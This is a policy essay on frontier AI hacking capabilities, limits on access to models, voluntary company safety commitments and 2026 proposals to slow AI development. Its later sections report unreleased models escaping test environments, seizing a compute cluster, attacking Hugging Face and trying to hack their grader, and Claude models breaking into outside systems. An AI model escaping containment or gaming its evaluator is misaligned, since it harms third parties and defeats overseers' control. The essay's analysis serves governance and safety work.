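Some security professionals thought the alarm excessive. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, calls the model "a real technical advance" but says nobody yet knows enough about its practical effect to justify the wider reaction. Epoch AI takes the risk more seriously and expects that if everyone had such a model, organisations would need to patch their software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

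### How long the head start lasted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for the models to attack. An attack on the first network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The table combines this result with later ones.

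| Test network | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control systems) | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
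| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

By one measure, the head start lasted five weeks at most. On 14 May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. But some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than Anthropic's partners had, and some used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

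The newer version did better in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but with only ten attempts per model, two equally able models would differ by three or more successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time. Epoch AI's fifteen benchmarks are stronger evidence, and they put GPT-5.5 about four months of normal progress behind.

By November, OpenAI's models had gone well past The Last Ones and solved Zero Energy, a network that follows many of the security practices experts recommend. Unlike in earlier networks, AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429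 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not that a member of the public could get them to do it, or that the models would succeed against a network whose staff were watching.

Open-weight models matter more for how long withholding works, because users can remove their safeguards. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, was six to seven months behind, level with closed models from March or April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview around that time, but GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with it, because Mythos Preview was so far above the models just before it. If open-weight developers are instead following the older trend about half a year behind, they will need seven more months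 to make up that jump and will match Mythos Preview around May 2027. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

The head start over the nearest rival was therefore a few weeks to a few months, and the head start over anyone with enough hardware to run a large open-weight model was between six months and a little over a year. Future head starts will be hard to extend by agreement, because developers can produce models that are good at hacking without aiming to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer that wanted only a better coding assistant could end up with the kind of model that others had agreed to withhold.

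### The cost of training a capability and the cost of using it

Training a model can cost a developer far more than a user pays each time the model does a task. Suppose it cost $100 million to train a model able to break into Zero Energy. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per successful attack, the same money would pay for about 600,000 attacks. An outsider who wants such a model has to spend the $100 million as long as every developer that has one withholds it, but if any of them publishes the weights, outsiders need to pay only the $168 per successful attack.

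The cost of using a model also falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents per question. The decline is fastest when a score has just been reached, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors arrive.

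If the cost of hacking fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, a $168 attack would cost $13 after one year and $1 after two. The actual rate may differ, since none of the five benchmarks tests hacking and rates vary even between similar tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another. Criminals also have expenses that cheaper AI may not reduce as much, such as the expense of collecting ransoms without getting caught. Even so, once a capable model is freely available, the cost of using it is unlikely to prevent attacks for long.

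The cost of training frontier models is rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), because developers keep building larger models. But the cost of training a model that only matches an older one is falling. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

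### Followers catch up while the leader moves ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain both movements with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of compute f_h(i), which depends on the price of hardware. That compute produces a performance f_a(f_h(i)), which depends on the quality of the algorithms. Cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress both raise the performance that a given sum can buy. This has two consequences:

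- **The access effect:** a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more actors can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given sum of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels that nobody had reached before.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion when the capability first appears, and that the cost of reaching any given capability then falls tenfold a year. Suppose also that the leading developer's training budget starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year.

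| Years later | Cost of training the old capability | What the leader's newest model would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $100 million | $35 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | $1.2 trillion |

After two years, a small company can afford the dangerous capability, but by then the leader has a model that nobody could have afforded at the start. A leader that withholds its best model can therefore stay ahead indefinitely without keeping any particular capability scarce.

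AISI's data allow a rough estimate of how much this helps defenders who use the leader's newest model against attackers with older ones. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. With an open-weight lag of six and a half months, a defender's model could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as an attacker's at the slower rate, and 2.6 times as long at the faster one. Faster progress gives defenders with the newest models a larger technical advantage, but it also produces more new abilities every six months, and people have to respond to each of them.

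Pilz and colleagues warn that the leader's advantage shrinks near a performance ceiling, where further improvement stops being useful. In software security, a ceiling could help defenders. If a program has few flaws left, as curl may, a better model won't help an attacker find many more. Most software has had far less scrutiny than curl, so it is probably far from that ceiling.

A better model helps less against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker model. The time gained by withholding is therefore likely to be more useful against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, unless governments use it for preparations that don't depend on finding a cure.

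### What defenders did with the time

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that withholding a model can lengthen this buffer but can't prevent the capability from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation has been feasible because building a bomb still takes a lot of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. If the amount of uranium needed kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks a permanent ban on dangerous AI capabilities would similarly become more invasive and less effective each year.

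Toner proposes delaying the spread a little and using the time to prepare. Governments could help operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could defend against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Better forecasting would give them more time by letting this work begin before a dangerous model exists. Toner acknowledges that there may be too little time if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once, and doesn't expect the strategy to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

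Project Glasswing was an early test of this approach, and the participants found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under seven weeks, and that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. The security firm VulnCheck later examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

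By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws in roughly seven months, or 31 a month. At that rate, fixing the rest would take 13 years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and large partners may have fixed flaws in their own products that never appeared in the ledger. But a backlog of thousands is serious when open-weight models are six or seven months behind, because an attacker could use a model as good as Mythos Preview to find many of the same flaws.

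The backlog also suggests that faster patching would have helped more than withholding the model for longer. At 31 fixes a month, withholding it for seven more months would have allowed about 217 more fixes, but only if no rival released a comparable model in the meantime. Doubling the rate of repair would have added as many fixes, regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations. Partners could also use the credits to write patches, but open-source maintainers still had to check each report and make sure the repair broke nothing else. More money for maintainers might have made better use of the time the model was withheld.

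Fixing a flaw doesn't immediately protect everyone either. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed, then attack organisations that haven't installed it. Since Mythos Preview's greatest strength was turning known flaws into exploits, hospitals and small utilities that update slowly may be in the most danger just after a patch comes out.

### Who gets the model first

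Withholding the model also gave one company a great deal of power, because Anthropic decided which organisations could use a tool capable of breaking into every major operating system. Most of the launch partners it named were large American companies. Some of them, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over competitors. In May, Axios reported that companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access. Even after the programme expanded in June, it included only about 200 organisations, a tiny share of those that might be attacked.

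The excluded organisations still benefited from some of the work. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer. But an organisation outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to examine software it had written for itself, where its most serious flaws may be.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally that restricting the spread of AI prevents beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that such restrictions can threaten democratic accountability. These objections are strong against permanent or compulsory restrictions,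 but weaker against a company holding back its own product for a few months. However, the public has even less say in a company's decision than in a government's.

Wider access would help more defenders, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal. If each organisation had a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one failure would be 22 percent a year with 50 organisations and 63 percent with 200. A stolen account is less dangerous than stolen weights, because the developer can monitor it and shut it down. Anthropic could therefore admit many more defenders at a tolerable risk, as long as they used the model on computers it controlled. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body could eventually take over such large security projects. If that body also decided who got access, a company that sells the model would no longer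 make that decision.

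## Safety commitments by AI companies

Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview. In a joint commitment, several companies make the same safety promise at once, which gives each some assurance that its rivals will bear the same burden. AI companies have made such promises at three government events since 2023. All three sets of promises were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

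### From sixteen companies to six

In July 2023, seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, let outsiders test them, protect unreleased weights from theft and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Several promises applied only to future models more powerful than any then available, and the companies set no deadline. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

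Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it measured severe risks and at what level it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

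Only six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a first set with the White House.

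| Commitments | Company signatories | Main promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, stop if risks exceed its limits | February 2025 for the framework |
| White House, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls; 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards |

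The companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have the strongest public models, signed all three sets of commitments, but several companies with weaker models did not. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024 and attended the 2026 meeting, but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot signed none of the three, but three other Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments.

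In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compared them with Western promises in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) and found a good deal of overlap, including on testing models for dangerous behaviour and being open about their limits. But the Chinese commitments have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop at a defined level of risk, so DeepSeek has not promised to withhold a model if its tests go badly.

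### What the accord asks for

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, drafted the White House AI safety accord, which covers his own company. He reportedly began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies that signed already followed several of the accord's practices. The companies will comply fully with those parts of the accord, but will change little by doing so.

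The outside audit is the part of the accord most likely to change companies' behaviour, but its terms are vague. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm and would profit from stricter rules, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company could keep its promise even if it hired the firm that designed its controls or excluded its most serious risks from the audit. Gan adds that companies need not publish the results. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a demanding audit from an easy one, which gives companies little reason to pay for the demanding one.

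*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later legislation. Even if Congress made the four layers law, each company would still set its own pace, and in Gan's model the accord does not slow the race.

### How well companies kept their earlier promises

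Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

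A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, since companies have good reasons to say little about security. The low score therefore mostly measures how well outsiders can check the promise. Being hard to check is still a serious weakness in a commitment meant to coordinate companies, because a company that can't see its rivals' precautions has less reason to pay for its own.

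The first seven signatories scored higher on average than those that joined later. Compliance may fall as more companies join a commitment, but the gap could also reflect differences between the companies' businesses. Most of the first seven were training large general-purpose models, while the later group included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly build products for businesses, so some of the promises barely applied to them.

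The Seoul commitments give a clearer test, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. By the end of 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published one, including ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four that joined later. Joining late therefore made little visible difference, though four companies are too few to prove much. Company size does not explain the pattern either, since Samsung had not published a framework and Magic, a small coding start-up, had.

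Location better explains which signatories published a framework. Nine of the eleven US signatories had done so, compared with three of the six from Canada, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and none of the three from China. American companies faced more questions from journalists, employees and researchers who had read their rivals' frameworks. A signatory that faced no such scrutiny could miss the deadline with almost no consequences.

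Publishing a safety framework is the easiest part of what the companies promised in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The companies' strongest promise was to stop if a risk became intolerable, but almost none of them had put a number on the risk they would tolerate or named a capability at which they would pause development. The criteria are demanding, and a company may take precautions that its framework doesn't mention. But if a company never defines intolerable risk, outsiders can't show that it has broken its promise to stop.

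### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies have also written exceptions into their frameworks that let them relax a safeguard if a competitor goes without it. These exceptions have grown broader over time.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, in which case Anthropic wrote that "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". The October 2024 version widened the exception to cover cases where another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements because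 "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The 2024 wording let Anthropic relax its requirements only if a rival was acting recklessly. Version 3.0, of February 2026, went further and dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are in the second group, so they depend on rivals accepting them too. In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving safety.

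OpenAI also made its safety commitments depend more on what competitors do. Its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever competitors did. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

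### How one defection can release the rest

Suppose that companies A, B and C each receive 100 requests a month for help with a serious crime, and that each has a safeguard that blocks 90 of them, so 30 requests succeed in total. A and B have conditional clauses in their safety commitments. A, the market leader, watches B closely but ignores small competitors, while B watches all its competitors.

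Suppose company C runs short of money and removes its safeguard to cut costs and attract customers. Company B then removes its own safeguard, invoking a clause in its commitment that permits this. Company A would have ignored C, but B is its main rival, so A removes its safeguard too. The damage depends on what happens to the people A and B would have turned away.

| Requests that succeed each month | Nobody switches to C | Half switch | All switch |
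|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep the safeguard | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only C removes it | 120 | 210 | 300 |
| A and B follow | 300 | 300 | 300 |

If everyone whom A and B refuse goes to C, their safeguards achieve nothing and removing them does no further harm. The clauses are meant for this situation. If half switch, A and B together add 90 successful requests by removing their safeguards. Each can still call its own contribution small, since B raises the total from 210 to 255 and A then raises it to 300. If nobody switches, following C more than doubles the harm. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid relaxing safeguards in the last two cases, but only if the company judged correctly how many criminals would switch, which it would have little means of measuring. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weaker restraint. B could keep that promise while cutting the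 share of requests it blocks from 90 to 20 percent.

The more developers there are, the likelier it is that one of them drops a safeguard. Without conditional clauses, the others would keep theirs.

Open-weight models make the problem more predictable. Users can remove these models' safeguards, so once one of the models reaches a dangerous capability, a company with a conditional clause can argue that its condition has been met. Open-weight models have recently lagged the leading models in hacking ability by six or seven months, so a safeguard kept only until they caught up would last about that long.

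There is still a reasonable case for the clauses. A company gains less from dropping a safeguard if it expects rivals to quickly do the same, so a conditional promise can discourage the first defection. Companies may also accept stricter rules if they have a way out, and an exit that requires a public announcement is better than a quiet one. Anthropic's original promise to pause was close to unconditional, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

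### Does restraint only change who leads?

The companies defend these exceptions by arguing that if one developer stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead. Anthropic wrote in the 2026 version of its policy that the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Amodei now favours slowing AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

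This argument is strongest for a long unilateral pause in training. Even there it is overstated, since in Gan's model one lab's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what it would if it bound everyone. The argument is much weaker as a defence of relaxing safeguards on a product. Refusing to help customers make a biological weapon loses a company little revenue and takes almost no research time, so the company can keep that safeguard and stay in the lead. The argument's strength is in between for more burdensome safeguards, such as protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service, which could slow a company's own researchers considerably.

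The argument also assumes that the company making it is more careful than whoever would replace it. Every frontier developer can believe this about itself, but it can't be true of all of them.

### Preparing for prevention to fail

AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing a disaster at a single company. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use internal capability triggers sorted by type of hazard. Frameworks organised this way have no agreed response if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's systems but cannot improve itself further, or a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. The people in charge would have to work out a response together for the first time during the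 crisis.

Even very reliable prevention leaves a need for joint response to incidents. If each new model has a 99 percent chance of causing no serious incident, three developers that each release five models a year together have a 14 percent chance of at least one incident in a year, and twenty such developers have a 63 percent chance. Joint response therefore becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows, but it also becomes harder to organise.

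Mengesha attributes the neglect partly to free-riding. Companies also prefer to keep their intentions vague, because a published plan limits what they can do under commercial pressure and weakens their position with regulators.

Other dangerous fields have systems for reporting incidents or rating their severity. International health rules require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, which lets officials in different countries judge severity without first arguing about terms. These systems developed over decades, often after accidents. Mengesha thinks AI governance can't wait for the same process, because AI incidents could be more severe and leave less time to react.

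The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, it could warn two companies if each planned to shut down a model that the other's emergency response depended on. To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The bonds would require a law or a government contract, since few companies would post them voluntarily.

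Mengesha thinks Anthropic's conditional clause has the right form because it lets others know in advance how the company will respond to an event. But the clause only relaxes a safeguard. A company could use the same form to tighten one, for instance by promising to suspend a feature within a day if a competitor reported that criminals were exploiting an equivalent feature.

The registry wouldn't need every company to take part. Mengesha argues that we should judge such arrangements by whether they improve on the present situation, and that partial coordination can do so even if it guarantees nothing. This is true of sharing warnings, since one company's warning is still useful when another company stays silent, but not of weakest-link measures such as keeping a dangerous model out of circulation, which a single company can defeat by releasing it.

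A few willing companies could help each other by sharing warnings about incidents. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. A prompt, detailed warning from whichever company saw the problem first could have led the other two to check their test environments, even if no other developer had taken part.

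In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In October 2026, the White House task force overseeing the accord told companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Few governments are ready to use such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

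### The "race to the top"

Amodei's more hopeful theory is that a careful company can lead its rivals to become more careful too. It publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt, and its good practices attract employees and customers, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. As evidence, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He says that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is one side's account of private conversations, and Amodei doesn't name the practices, but the mechanism is believable in an industry that competes fiercely for a small number of researchers.

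Safety frameworks are the best public example of a practice spreading from one AI company to others. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Less than two years after Anthropic's publication, twelve companies had one. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because METR had developed much of the idea and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit.

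Government testing spread more slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give a US government institute access to new models before release. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted similar arrangements with the institute's successor in May 2026. By then, Mythos Preview had alarmed officials about hacking, and that alarm may explain the later agreements better than the first two companies' example does.

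The outline of each practice spread furthest. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could score 52 percent on their criteria by adopting the best existing version of each practice. The highest actual score was 35 percent, so even the leading company fell well short of matching its rivals' best practices. Weaker practices spread as well. After Anthropic broadened its conditional clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt some measures only if others did, and OpenAI added its clause two months later. Competition gives companies as much reason to copy an exception as a safeguard, though each company may have reached the idea independently.

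Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy also depends on companies competing for the same researchers. A researcher choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can influence both, but has little effect on a developer in Beijing or Abu Dhabi that hires from a different pool. As more countries build frontier models, a smaller share of developers will face this pressure. It may also weaken everywhere if AI systems do more of the research and companies depend less on the researchers they recruit.

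Legislation can extend safety practices to companies that feel no pressure to adopt them voluntarily. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a developer can include a clause that lets it relax a safeguard when a rival does and still comply.

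## Slowing the frontier: the 2026 proposals

Neither California's law nor the White House accord limits how quickly a company may make its models more capable. Pacing would limit this by slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. In 2023 every leading AI company ignored a public call to stop, but on a single day in September 2026, leaders of four of them endorsed a slower pace.

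### Why the 2023 pause letter failed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No leading developer paused, and four months later Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

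The letter gave no company a reason to expect that its rivals would stop too. Outsiders couldn't check whether a developer was training a larger model in secret, and no government imposed the moratorium the letter suggested as a fallback. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the idea made little sense then for a different reason, that nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. That may be right about alignment research, but governments could have used the time to build the auditing and monitoring that pacing still lacks.

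### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

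The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, as did Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In race models, joint restraint often depends on such common knowledge. Signing is easy, so the statement is weak evidence of what companies would give up, though it is better evidence of what people inside them believe.

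IFP, a Washington think tank, objects that the statement doesn't justify its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. It proposes an if-then version, in which the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. The government would encourage companies to move compute and staff away from that research only if it crossed a set threshold. Those resources would go to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. People who doubt that automation will speed up research could accept this rule because they expect it never to apply. AI could still improve much faster under it than it does today.

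### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's three steps

The same month, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, the attacks were unrelated to the models' task, and the models also tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

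In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors.

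Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step needs the consent of only one company, the second needs the consent of several companies, and the third needs the consent of rival states.

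The essay also ranks possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that even rivals might accept a speed limit, because each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress.

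### Quick agreement and slow action

Musk endorsed the essay within about an hour. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, it would show they only wanted rules that favoured them.

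The White House was less receptive. ABC News listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The White House accord, signed 17 days after the essay, did not address the pace of AI development.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that this delay is long for a race in which leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

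Amodei also outlined legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI and pacing in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

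### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would work inside an AI company and have offices, access badges and company laptops there. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors governments sometimes place inside banks.

A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's consent, as Anthropic has done. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they would let companies that had agreed to slow down check whether the others were complying. This would require every company in the agreement to admit evaluators and let them report breaches to its competitors or a regulator. Since restraint can depend on detecting cheating quickly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company that kept evaluators out could undermine the whole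 agreement.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety

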